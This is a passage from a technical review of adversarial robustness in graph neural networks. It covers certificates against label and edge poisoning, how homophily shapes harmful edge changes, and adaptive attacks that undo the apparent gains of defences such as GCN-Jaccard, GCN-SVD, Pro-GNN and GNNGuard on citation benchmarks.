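Splitting the edges fails for a similar reason. Each model then has all the labels but only its share of the edges. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 50 parts each model has about 160 edges for 2,810 papers, and most papers have no neighbours. A GCN without edges is an ordinary network that classifies papers by their words. Gosch and colleagues rightly conclude that an ordinary network sets the minimum for a useful certificate, because it is immune to every change of edges. On Cora-ML it classifies 74.0 per cent of papers correctly, and the vote of the GCNs falls below that at about 30 parts. Gosch and colleagues also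 tested PGNNCert, an earlier voting certificate for edges, and found it below this minimum on every dataset they tried.

### Filling the gaps with guesses

Gosch and colleagues fix the method by letting each model add guessed labels, or pseudo-labels, to its own part. They first spread the few real labels along the links with label propagation. At each step, a node takes 90 per cent of its new class scores from its neighbours and the rest from its own label, if it has one. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class then get pseudo-labels. A GNN trains on the enlarged set, and its 50 most confident predictions per class become further pseudo-labels.

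With 80 parts on Cora-ML, about ten real labels turn into several hundred. Label propagation comes before the GNN because it has no weights to train and can work with ten labels, whereas a GNN needs more.

The proof still holds because each part's pseudo-labels depend only on that part's own labels. One flipped label may spoil hundreds of pseudo-labels, but they are all in the same part, so the attacker gains only one vote.

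To add edges, the method trains a GNN on the sparse part, uses it to predict a class for every paper, and links the pairs of papers that the GNN most confidently assigns to the same class. It may add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has. It then trains a second GNN on the result. With 800 parts on Cora-ML, each part has about ten real edges, so nearly all its links come from guesses based on words and labels. Such a model probably makes little use of the citation network.

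The accuracies fit this doubt. Across three types of GNN, accuracy without an attack recovered to about 80 per cent when Gosch and colleagues split the labels, 76 per cent when they split the edges, and 67 per cent when they split both. The 76 per cent for edges is only slightly better than the accuracy of a network that ignores links, which reaches 74.0 per cent on Cora-ML and 73.1 per cent on Pubmed.

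The guarantees cover only small changes compared with the attacks in the rest of the literature. With 80 parts, no prediction can be guaranteed safe against more than 40 flipped labels, under 5 per cent of the 843. Attackers in tests of CoLAT flipped up to 50 per cent of labels. With 800 parts, the limit is 400 changed edges, and a prediction reaches it only if all 800 models agree. That limit is about 5 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML, which is Metattack's usual budget. If an attacker may change both labels and edges, the smaller networks allow only about ten parts, and Gosch and colleagues report hardly any guarantee against even one change.

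A certificate gives a lower limit, so the vote may be more robust than the proof shows. An attack that changed edges to harm a single GCN had almost no effect on a vote of 800 models. But that attack was not adaptive, and nobody has yet built one that takes the splitting into account.

### Exact certificates for very few labels

LabelCert, a different kind of certificate published by Sabanayagam and colleagues in 2025, works best when labels are scarce. It relies on the fact that training an infinitely wide neural network is equivalent to fitting a much simpler model with a fixed measure of similarity between nodes, called the neural tangent kernel. This turns the inner problem of label poisoning into a set of explicit conditions. Since each label is either flipped or not, an integer solver can then find the worst possible set of flips. The answer is exact, whereas a vote gives only a lower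 limit, but strictly speaking it applies to infinitely wide networks and not to a GCN with 16 hidden values.

The search grows quickly with the number of labels. An attacker who may flip 4 of 40 labels has 91,390 ways to choose them. For 14 of 140 labels, also 10 per cent, there are more than a billion billion ways. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 40 labels in one passage and at 100 to 200 in another, and say the method is workable only for two classes. By either figure, the method is too slow for their own experiments, although the higher limit would cover the 140 labels of the original Cora split if Cora had only two topics.

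They compared the two methods on a two-class version of Cora-ML. The table gives certified accuracy and its standard deviation. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test papers whose prediction is correct and provably safe.

| Labels the attacker may flip | Vote with pseudo-labels | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

The difference at 5 per cent is far smaller than the variation between runs. At 10 per cent, both methods leave about two thirds of the papers without a guarantee.

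The voting method also depends on linked papers sharing a topic, which both label propagation and the added edges assume. On random graphs with adjustable homophily, Gosch and colleagues found that their certificates began to help when 60 per cent of edges joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results only above 70 per cent. Cora, at 81 per cent, is well above that threshold.

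## Homophily and which edge changes do damage

Metattack makes nearly all its changes around the labelled papers. Whether it links or separates two papers there depends on their topics, which can be explained by counting votes.

Suppose a paper has $d$ neighbours, all on its own topic, and a model counts one equal vote from each neighbour and one from the paper itself, through its self-loop. The right topic then leads every other topic by $d+1$ votes. Deleting a link removes a right vote, and adding a link to a paper on another topic adds a wrong one. Either change lowers the lead by one, so $d+1$ changes produce a tie and $d+2$ produce an error. For a paper with four links, an error takes six changes. Nettack's usual budget is also $d+2$.

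Deletions alone cannot cause an error here, because the attacker can delete only $d$ links and the paper's own vote remains. At least two of the changes must therefore be additions. The added links must go to papers on the same wrong topic, since four links to four different topics lower the lead by only one vote.

The example has one layer, whereas the standard GCN has two, and it assumes that the words of every paper identify its topic perfectly. Real papers often contain words that fit several topics and have neighbours on other topics, so fewer changes can be enough.

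Averaging also makes additions look more harmful than deletions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, consider a node with $n_1$ neighbours in its own class and $n_2$ in another, and take the share $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$ as the model's confidence in the right class. With four neighbours in its own class and one in the other, the confidence is 0.80. Deleting a link to its own class lowers it to 0.75, while adding a link to the other class lowers it to 0.67. Both changes leave the node with two more neighbours in its own class than in the other, so they bring it equally close to being misclassified. But the addition lowers the confidence more, so an attacker who follows the gradient will favour it.

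Additions also offer far more choice. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges to delete and about 3.9 million unlinked pairs of papers to connect.

### What Metattack changes, and what DICE gets wrong

Zügner and Günnemann sorted Metattack's changes to Cora-ML by type. The table gives each type's share in per cent.

| | Papers on the same topic | Papers on different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Link added | 9.4 | 71.4 |
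| Link deleted | 15.3 | 3.9 |

About 87 per cent of the changes lower homophily, most of them by linking papers on different topics. The other 13 per cent raise it. Some of these may be mistakes, because the attack works with guessed topics and about one guess in six is wrong. For example, it may have linked two papers on the same topic because their guessed topics differed.

An attack can lower homophily and still do little harm. DICE uses every true label, so all its changes lower homophily. When it changed 10 per cent of Cora-ML's edges, a GCN's error rose only from 16.6 to 19.5 per cent, whereas Metattack raised it to 34.5 per cent. On Citeseer, with 5 per cent of edges changed, Liu and colleagues found that DICE did less harm to a GCN than completely random changes, leaving its accuracy at 69.0 per cent instead of 67.8.

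DICE picks its papers at random, so most of its changes are far from the labelled papers. Many also affect well-connected papers, for which one more misleading link matters little. Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns in the links that Metattack added, comparing how far apart the two papers had been, how many links each had, and how many shortest paths ran through the new link. They found only a slight preference for distant papers with few links, and did not explain why the changes do so much damage. Part of the explanation is that the changes are concentrated around labelled papers, which Li and colleagues measured four years later.

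Liu and colleagues tested the role of homophily with an attack designed to keep it high. They added a penalty to the attacker's loss that grows as homophily falls. On Cora, the attack without the penalty lowered homophily by 0.042 and a GCN's accuracy by 13.0 percentage points. With the penalty, it lowered homophily by only 0.017 but accuracy by 8.8 points, so it caused two thirds of the accuracy loss with 40 per cent of the fall in homophily. On Citeseer, it caused 60 per cent of the accuracy loss with just under half the fall in homophily.

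Attackers have reason to accept this loss of strength because a drop in homophily can reveal an attack. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposes a similar restriction for attacks that insert new nodes, in which the new links should preserve the distribution of homophily across nodes, much as Nettack preserves the distribution of degrees. This restriction is harder to check one edge at a time than Nettack's, so the method uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

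### When a harmful change must lower homophily

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved conditions under which a harmful change must lower homophily. They analysed a two-layer GCN without its ReLU and with a plain mean instead of the degree weights. Their graph has $C$ classes, and every node near the training nodes or the target has $d$ links, a fraction $h$ of them to its own class and the rest spread evenly over the other classes. Every node's features indicate its class equally clearly.

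After training, the attacker adds or deletes a single link between the target and another node, which Zhu and colleagues call the *gambit*. The gambit has $d_a$ links, and the model classifies it correctly. The effect of the link then depends on the sign of one quantity, which is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{d+1}+\left(q-\frac{1-q}{C-1}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1+h\,d_a}{d_a+1}$$

The link carries features to the target along two routes. The first term represents the gambit's own features, which reach the target in one mixing step and stay there in the next because of the target's self-loop. The bracket represents the features the gambit passes on after mixing with its own neighbours. $q$ is the share of the gambit's class in this mixture, and the bracket subtracts the average share of each other class.

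If the total is positive, the link pulls the target towards the gambit's class. The attacker does harm by adding a link to a node of another class or deleting a link to a node of the target's own class, and both changes lower homophily. If the total is negative, the link pushes the target away from the gambit's class, and the opposite changes do harm.

Theorem 1 covers graphs in which $h$ is at least $1/C$, the value expected if links were random and the classes equally large. Then $q$ is greater than $1/C$, so the bracket and the total are both positive. Any one change that harms the target therefore lowers homophily. By the same theorem, a change to the target's own links does more harm than a change two links away, which agrees with Nettack's results for direct and influencer attacks. Zhu and colleagues note that the converse is false, since a change can lower homophily and still do little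 harm. DICE makes many such changes.

Theorem 2 covers heterophilous graphs, where the number of links matters. A gambit with many links mostly passes on the features of its neighbours, and these mostly belong to other classes. Take five classes, a target with ten links, and a graph with no links at all within a class, so that $h=0$:

| Links of the gambit | First term | Bracket | Total | Harmful new link |
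|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | To another class |
| 20 | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.10 | To the target's own class |

With the second gambit, the attacker does harm by linking the target to a node of its own class, which raises homophily. For this to be possible, the gambit needs at least

$$d_a\ge\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

links. In the example the right side is $48/7\approx 6.9$, so seven links are enough. If the target has no more than $C-2$ links, which is three here, the reversal cannot happen with any gambit. It also requires a very low $h$. With a gambit of 20 links, $h$ must be below 0.084.

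These proofs apply only to a change of one edge in a model whose weights stay fixed, so they do not cover Metattack, which changes hundreds of edges and does its damage through training. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that the new link leaves the weights of the target's other neighbours unchanged, and they had to exclude one value of $h$ at which mixing removes all information about the classes.

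### Single changes on real graphs

To see whether the theorems describe real attacks, Zhu and colleagues ran Nettack with a budget of one change per target. They used the three citation networks and two other graphs, FB100 (a Facebook network) and Snap (a sample from a patent network). The table counts the changes that harmed correctly classified targets and gives the percentage of those changes that lowered homophily. The last column uses the classes that a GCN predicts on the clean graph instead of the true classes.

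| Graph | Classes | $h$ | Harmful changes | Lowered homophily, true classes | Lowered homophily, predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.80 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 121 | 100 | 100 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 153 | 100 | 100 |
| FB100 | 2 | 0.53 | 112 | 50 | 100 |
| Snap | 5 | 0.13 | 51 | 65 | 100 |

On the citation networks, every harmful change lowered homophily, as Theorem 1 predicts. All but one of the 587 changes in the table were additions.

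The results for the other two graphs are less simple. On Snap, 35 per cent of the harmful new links joined nodes of the same true class, compared with 13 per cent of the existing links, so the additions raised homophily as measured by true class. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the GCN's errors. Whenever Nettack linked a target to a node of the same true class, the GCN had put that node in a different class. The theorems assume that the GCN classifies the gambit correctly, so they apply to these cases only if "class" means the predicted class.

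The agreement is perfect with predicted classes, but this is less surprising because Nettack chooses links by the scores of a surrogate that closely resembles a GCN. A node that the surrogate misclassifies will usually pull the target towards the node's predicted class rather than its true one.

The experiment also gives no evidence for the reversal in Theorem 2. On FB100 and Snap, almost all the gambits had one or two links, and none had more than five. FB100 has about 77 links per node, so Nettack must have selected these rare nodes. These nodes work well as gambits because a neighbour with few links passes on more of its own features.

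The reversal was unlikely to appear in either graph. FB100 has two classes and an $h$ of 0.53, just above one half, so strictly speaking Theorem 1 applies to it. Nodes in Snap have about five links on average. For a target with five links and five classes, the formula requires an $h$ below 0.067 however many links the gambit has, and Snap's $h$ is twice that. The reversal has therefore been shown only for an idealised graph.

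### Keeping a node's own features apart

An attacker who changes only edges cannot alter the words of the target paper. A GCN makes poor use of this, because it mixes the paper's words with those of its neighbours before applying any weights, and can no longer tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend a design that researchers had already found useful on heterophilous graphs, in which the model processes the two separately. GraphSAGE, a GNN from 2017, is an example. Leaving out some details, its layer computes

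$$r_v'=\sigma\Big(W_1\,r_v+W_2\,\operatorname{mean}_{u\in N(v)}r_u\Big)$$

where $r_v$ is the current representation of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training can give the node's own features more influence through $W_1$ and its neighbours less through $W_2$.

Theorem 3 applies to a simpler layer, which gives a weight of $\alpha$ to the node's own features and $1-\alpha$ to the mean of its neighbours' features. An ordinary mean over a node and its four neighbours corresponds to $\alpha=0.2$. Under the theorem, any higher $\alpha$ reduces the harm of a single change on a homophilous graph, with $h$ above $1/C$.

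In the voting example, setting $\alpha=0.6$ gives the paper's own words 60 per cent of the vote, so no number of new links can produce an error. But this relies on the words identifying the topic perfectly. On Cora, a network that uses only the words classifies about 65 per cent of papers correctly, and a model with a very high $\alpha$ loses much of the accuracy that the links add.

Zhu and colleagues compared models under poisoning. Metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges, and Nettack made as many changes for each target as the target had links. They chose Nettack's targets at random, because selecting nodes that a GCN classifies correctly would have favoured the GCN. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column and the Metattack results cover all test papers, while the Nettack results cover only the targets. The five models between the GCN and the network without links all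 treat a node's own features separately in some way.

| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, Metattack | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Metattack | Citeseer, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| GPR-GNN | 81.8 | 48.3 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 24.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2 | 54.7 | 36.7 | 59.7 | 31.7 |
| H2GCN | 83.9 | 57.8 | 38.9 | 54.3 | 27.2 |
| CPGNN | 80.7 | 74.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 40.6 |
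| APPNP | 72.9 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 49.7 | 56.1 |
| Network without links | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 70.6 |

GraphSAGE and H2GCN are about as accurate as a GCN on clean data, and under Nettack on Cora they classify twice as many targets correctly as the GCN does. APPNP first predicts each paper's topic from its words, then repeatedly mixes neighbours' predictions, giving the first prediction a fixed weight $\alpha$ each time. It is the most robust of these GNNs to Nettack, but its accuracy on the clean Cora graph is ten points lower.

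Even so, a network that ignores links beats every GNN in the table under Nettack. Under Metattack, only CPGNN beats it, a model that learns how often each pair of classes is linked instead of assuming that neighbours share a class. The separate design recovers part of the loss, but discarding the links would mostly have worked better on these attacked graphs.

The design can also be combined with other defences. Before training, GCN-SVD simplifies the adjacency matrix to remove unusual links, and under Nettack on Cora it classified 53.3 per cent of targets correctly. Replacing its GCN with GraphSAGE raised this to 71.7 per cent, higher than the accuracy of the network without links.

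These gains may be overstated. Zhu and colleagues created each set of changes once, using a surrogate that resembles a GCN, and tested all models on it. A model that works differently from a GCN may look robust only because nobody attacked it directly.

Their certificates partly answer this objection, because they cover every attack within their limits. They used *randomised smoothing*, which takes a model's most frequent answer across many randomly altered copies of the graph. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that a small change cannot alter the result. On Cora, the guarantee covered an average of 1.75 deleted edges for a GCN, 2.43 for GraphSAGE and 8.52 for APPNP. For added edges, the averages were 0.06, 0.13 and 1.86. The random copies lose 40 per cent of the graph's edges but gain only 0.1 per cent of the edges it lacks, which may explain much of the gap between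 deletions and additions. It does not explain the differences between models, because the random changes were the same for all of them.

Ngo and colleagues later found a smaller advantage for GraphSAGE. On average across three citation networks and budgets of one to five changes, Nettack's poisoning caused errors on 48 per cent of GraphSAGE's targets, compared with 53 to 57 per cent for the three other undefended models. This study too used the same surrogate for every target model.

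A model built for heterophilous graphs is not automatically robust. GPR-GNN, for example, keeps the node's own features as a separate term, yet it does hardly better than a GCN under Nettack and worse under Metattack on Citeseer. *EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation: GPR-GNN learns from the training data how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, and it may even learn that direct neighbours usually have different labels. An attack can widen the difference in homophily between the training and test parts of the graph, and the learned weights are then wrong for the test nodes.

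EvenNet uses only nodes an even number of steps away. Suppose there are two classes and each link independently joins nodes of the same class with probability $h$. The two ends of a two-step path share a class if both links join nodes of the same class or both join nodes of different classes, which happens with probability $h^2+(1-h)^2$. This is 0.82 at both $h=0.9$ and $h=0.1$, so the model can use the same rule whether most links join nodes of the same class or of different classes.

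### What a test on citation networks alone misses

Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed all have an $h$ far above $1/C$. On such graphs, harmful edges nearly always join nodes of different classes, while ordinary edges rarely do. Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes is therefore a reasonable defense, but on a heterophilous graph it would remove most of the ordinary edges. Attacks also rank differently on heterophilous graphs. Among the seven attacks that Ngo and colleagues compared, Nettack had an average rank of 1.6 on citation networks but 5.5 on Squirrel and Chameleon.

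Some of the networks that people have most reason to attack may be heterophilous. Gong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily*, give the example of automated accounts on social networks, which tend to connect to ordinary users instead of to each other. A new link between a bot and a person is therefore not unusual, and a defence that treats links between unlike nodes as suspect, based on citation networks, would also treat most of the bot's genuine links as suspect.

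Homophily values are also hard to compare between graphs because, as Gong and colleagues point out, the fraction of same-class edges depends heavily on the number of classes. A value of 0.53 indicates almost no homophily on FB100, where random links between two equal classes would give 0.5. On a graph with seven equal classes, random links would give about 0.14, so 0.53 would indicate strong homophily.

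Adding a heterophilous graph to the test would not solve the problem if the graph's links barely help classification, if at all. Without an attack, a GCN classifies 54.2 per cent of test nodes correctly on FB100 and 26.7 per cent on Snap, while the network without links reaches 56.6 and 26.3 per cent. A defender could discard the links of either graph with almost no loss of accuracy, and edge attacks would then have no effect. A more informative test would use heterophilous graphs whose links do help, such as the two that Ma, Shah and colleagues studied.

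## Defences that trust similar neighbours, and what adaptive attacks did to them

On citation networks, a harmful new link almost always joins papers on different topics. A defender doesn't know most papers' topics but can see every paper's words and the overall pattern of links. Several popular defences use the words, the link pattern or both to find links that look out of place, and delete them or give them less weight. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes defences as ways of cleaning the graph or relying less on parts of it, and lists Pro-GNN, from 2020, as a representative example.

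### Deleting links between papers with no words in common

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that attacks mostly add edges, and that the new edges tend to join papers with different words. One paper they examined had three links. Nettack deleted its link to a similar paper and added links to two papers with which it shared no words.

In the first experiment, the GCN learned a weight for every edge. After a Nettack attack, an ordinary GCN misclassified the target with 0.998 confidence. With trainable edge weights, it chose the right class with 0.912 confidence and gave low weights to most links between papers with few words in common. The test covered only one target, but it suggested the shortcut of deleting such links before training.

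The shortcut, GCN-Jaccard, compares the sets of words $S_u$ and $S_v$ of two linked papers:

$$J_{uv}=\frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}$$

This is the number of words the two papers share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the five-paper example, suppose P contains "layer", "training", "image" and "data", Q contains "layer", "image" and "neuron", S contains "bound", "proof" and "sample", and T contains "bound", "proof" and "data".

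| Pair | Shared words | Different words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| P and S | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| P and T | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues deleted only edges with a similarity of zero. Here that removes the genuine link between P and S. Losing genuine edges did little harm in their tests on clean graphs, where the filter changed a GCN's accuracy from 80.9 to 80.7 per cent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 per cent on Citeseer.

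In the original tests on Cora-ML, a GCN attacked by Nettack classified one of 40 targets correctly without the filter and 24 with it. On Citeseer the filter raised the number from one to 31. Results for three other attacks were similar, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the defence does not depend on the attack. But none of the four attacks took the filter into account.

### Keeping the main pattern of the links

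GCN-SVD ignores the words and works on the adjacency matrix alone. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

$$A=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}$$

where the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the size of pattern $k$. GCN-SVD keeps the $r$ largest patterns, drops the others, and trains an ordinary GCN on the result. *DeepRobust* (2020), the paper on the software library of that name, gives the reason: Nettack mainly changes the small singular values, which this step removes.

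For example, suppose a graph has two groups of ten papers, and every paper is linked to all the others in its group and, for simplicity, to itself. Two patterns, one for each group, describe this graph completely. If an attacker links a paper in one group to a paper in the other and the defender again keeps two patterns, the value of the false link shrinks from 1 to 0.19, while the genuine links stay within 1 per cent of their old value.

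Real citation networks are less tidy, and the same step can weaken genuine links. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), which proposes a competing defence, reports that GCN-SVD does not always perform well on clean data. GCN-SVD looked strong under attack at first, for instance against Nettack in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

Pro-GNN combines both ideas and treats the graph itself as something to learn. It starts from the attacked matrix $A$ and looks for a cleaner matrix $S$, together with the weights $\theta$ of a GCN, that minimise

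$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;S,X)+\beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2+\beta_3\|S\|_*+\beta_4\|S\|_1$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and the second keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender was given. The third is the old smoothing penalty, which grows when a link joins papers with different words. The fourth term uses $\|S\|_*$, the sum of the singular values, and so favours a graph with few patterns. The fifth uses $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, and favours a graph with few links.

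Training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the graph. To update the graph, it takes a gradient step on the first three terms, then subtracts a small constant from every singular value of $S$ and sets negative results to zero. It does the same to the entries of $S$, and finally limits them to between 0 and 1. A false link between unlike papers loses a little weight each time, unless the training loss raises it again.

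### Comparing neighbours inside the network

GNNGuard leaves the stored graph alone and changes how much each neighbour counts. Before every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes,

$$C_{ij}=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

and ignores links for which this is below 0.1. In the first layer the representations are the words of the papers. In the second they are hidden values, which already include information from neighbours.

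Suppose a paper has three neighbours with similarities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. GNNGuard drops the last one and divides the other two by their sum, giving 0.625 and 0.375. It adds a self-loop with a weight of one third and replaces each weight $w$ by $e^w$, so the two neighbours get weights of 1.87 and 1.45. It then averages these weights with those of the previous layer. These steps follow the public code, which, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, differs from the published description. In this example the cutoff has more effect than the reweighting, because the exponential reduces the ratio between the two remaining neighbours' weights from 1.67 to 1.28.

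GCN-Jaccard, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard all assume that linked nodes have similar features. This is true of most citations, but on a heterophilous graph these defences would penalise many genuine links. They also need features, which PolBlogs lacks. With the identity matrix as a substitute, no two blogs share a feature, so the Jaccard filter and GNNGuard's first layer would delete every link. Pro-GNN's smoothing term would depend only on how many links each blog has, although its other terms would still work. Wu and colleagues tested their attack on PolBlogs but left it out of their tests of the filter. GCN-SVD needs no features and instead assumes that a few large patterns describe the genuine links.

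Non-binary features are a smaller obstacle, because cosine similarity can replace the Jaccard formula. *GANI* (2022), which introduces an attack with fake nodes, makes this substitution in its tests.

### Why an unsuccessful attack proves little

The robustness of a model within a budget is its accuracy on the worst graph the budget allows. Nobody can check all these graphs. On the trimmed Cora, an attacker with a budget of 5 per cent chooses 253 changes from about 3 million pairs of papers. An attack finds one bad graph, and the worst one is at least as bad:

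$$\min_{A'\text{ within budget}}\mathrm{acc}(A')\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}(A'_{\text{found}})$$

The accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound without any change to the model. Certificates give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

The bound can be very loose if the attack doesn't suit the model. Ngo and colleagues attacked ElasticGNN, another robust GNN, on the heterophilous network Chameleon, with five changes per target. Nettack caused errors on 8.7 per cent of the targets, while a simpler gradient attack caused errors on 30.1 per cent, more than three times as many.

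If a defence keeps 75 per cent accuracy under attack and a plain GCN keeps 65 per cent, the defence may be more robust, or the attack may be worse at finding the defence's weak points than the GCN's. The second explanation is especially likely when the attack was designed for a GCN and the defence filters out the links that such an attack adds.

Yet researchers tested almost all defences this way. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, most papers ran Nettack or Metattack against a GCN without its ReLU and then trained the defence on the resulting graph, often without saying so. Papers that reported using the projected-gradient attack usually aimed it at a GCN too.

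### Building attacks for particular defences

To find out how much this mattered, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defences they surveyed by how they work. They then picked seven to attack, usually the most cited with public code in each category, and fixed the choice before running any experiments. Four of the seven are described above. A fifth, RGCN, represents hidden values as probability distributions and gives uncertain ones less weight. The other two, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, do not rely on a rule for recognising bad links.

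An attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to build. Because the attacker knows the filter's rule, they can skip every pair of papers whose link it would delete. For Nettack, this means removing those pairs from the list of candidates. Gradient attacks need no change, because a link that the filter deletes doesn't affect the prediction and so has a gradient of zero.

In the five-paper example, an attacker who wants to link P to a paper on learning theory can't use S, which shares no words with P, but can use T, which shares the word "data". On real citation networks, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks on GCN-Jaccard linked papers on different topics just as often as attacks on a plain GCN did. Such papers share a word often enough that the filter leaves the attacker many links to choose from.

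GCN-SVD took three days. Nettack wastes its budget on links that the low-rank step then removes, and the gradient of a singular value decomposition is so unstable that gradient attacks don't work well either. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced this step, during the search only, with an estimate of how much of each change would survive. If $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the patterns that GCN-SVD keeps, the estimate for a change between papers $i$ and $j$ is

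$$W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^{\top}$$

In the example with two groups of ten, $P_{ii}$ is 0.1 for every paper, so the estimate is 0.1, while the true value is 0.19. The estimate is crude, but the attacker mainly needs to know which links survive better than others. In a citation network, the links that survive best are those to papers that already have many links, because such papers dominate the largest patterns. The attack on GCN-SVD changed links of papers that had about 20 links on average, compared with about two in the attack on a plain GCN.

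When the attack changed 2.5 per cent of the edges before training, GCN-SVD classified only 24 per cent of the test papers correctly. With 5 per cent of the edges changed after training, it classified 9 per cent correctly, fewer than random guessing among the seven topics would. GCN-SVD's designers had also tried an adaptive attack of their own. Although that attack could change every entry of the matrix by a fraction, it did much less damage, so an attack designed with knowledge of the defence is not necessarily strong.

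The obstacle to attacking GNNGuard was its cutoff at 0.1, which hides the gradient of every link below it. The attackers turned the cutoff off during their search and back on for the final test. The links they added joined papers with very similar words. They also deleted links more often, which GNNGuard can't reverse. Deletions made up 14 per cent of the changes in targeted attacks on GNNGuard, compared with 2 per cent in those on a plain GCN.

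The attack on Pro-GNN needed the most adjustment. Changes that worked against one trained copy often failed against another trained from different random weights, so Mujkanovic and colleagues trained several copies and attacked a randomly chosen one at each step. They dropped the low-rank term from these copies to save time. For poisoning, they combined the projected-gradient attack with Metattack's gradient through training, and started the search from changes that had already worked against a GCN. As with the other defences, they ran the final test on the complete model.

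### What was left of the gains

Many of the defences did badly with their published settings. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore tuned all seven, as well as the plain GCN, so that poor settings would not decide the outcome.

Their robustness score is the area between two lines on a plot of accuracy against the attacker's budget of changes. One line is the model's accuracy, and the other is the constant accuracy of a network that ignores the links. The area ends where the lines cross, because beyond that point the defender would do better to ignore the links. A score of 0 means no advantage over the network without links, and 1 would mean that every prediction stays correct. The table gives the scores for global attacks on Cora ML, first for changes designed against a GCN and then for changes designed against the model itself.

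| Model | Poisoning, made for GCN | Poisoning, made for this model | Evasion, made for GCN | Evasion, made for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
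| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

All seven defences look more robust than the GCN under attacks made for a GCN. When the attacks are made for the defences themselves, GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard do no better than the GCN, and mostly do worse. GNNGuard has the best score in the first column of results but loses more than half of it under attacks made for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40 per cent on average across all their comparisons, which include targeted attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases.

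A model can perform worse with a filter than without one. One likely reason is that the filter also deletes genuine links. A paper then has fewer neighbours, so each false link the filter misses has more weight.

Soft-Median-GDC kept the clearest advantage, scoring 0.29 against 0.21 for the GCN under evasion. It replaces the average over a node's neighbours with something close to a median. If four neighbours have the values 1, 1, 2 and 20, the mean is 6 but the median is 1.5, so one extreme neighbour has little influence. The method also includes nodes more than one link away, which gives it more values to compare. GRAND also kept a small lead. During training, it deletes all the words of randomly chosen papers, spreads the remaining words over several links, and trains the model to make the same prediction each time. Both advantages were smaller than the original papers had reported, and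 they almost disappeared under poisoning.

The comparison probably still flatters the defences. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN, while each attack on a defence was the first serious attempt. The bound for the GCN is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than the bounds for the others. (GNNGuard nonetheless did well in the 2026 tests by Ngo and colleagues, where the attacks used a shared surrogate.)

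Among these graph models, those with the highest clean accuracy also tended to be the most robust, whereas robust image models are often less accurate on clean data. Some effective attacks on a plain GCN changed the large patterns of the adjacency matrix as well as the small ones, which undermines the original argument for GCN-SVD.

### Old attacks as a minimum test

Few people who propose a defence will spend three days trying to break it, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their attacked graphs for others to test new defences on. If a defence loses its advantage over a GCN on even one of these graphs, it is not robust in the worst case, and no new attack is needed to show this.

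The graphs made to attack Pro-GNN are especially effective against other models. Under poisoning, they lower GNNGuard's score to 0.15, compared with 0.26 for the graphs made to attack a GCN. The graphs that sharply lower GCN-SVD's score hardly affect any other model.

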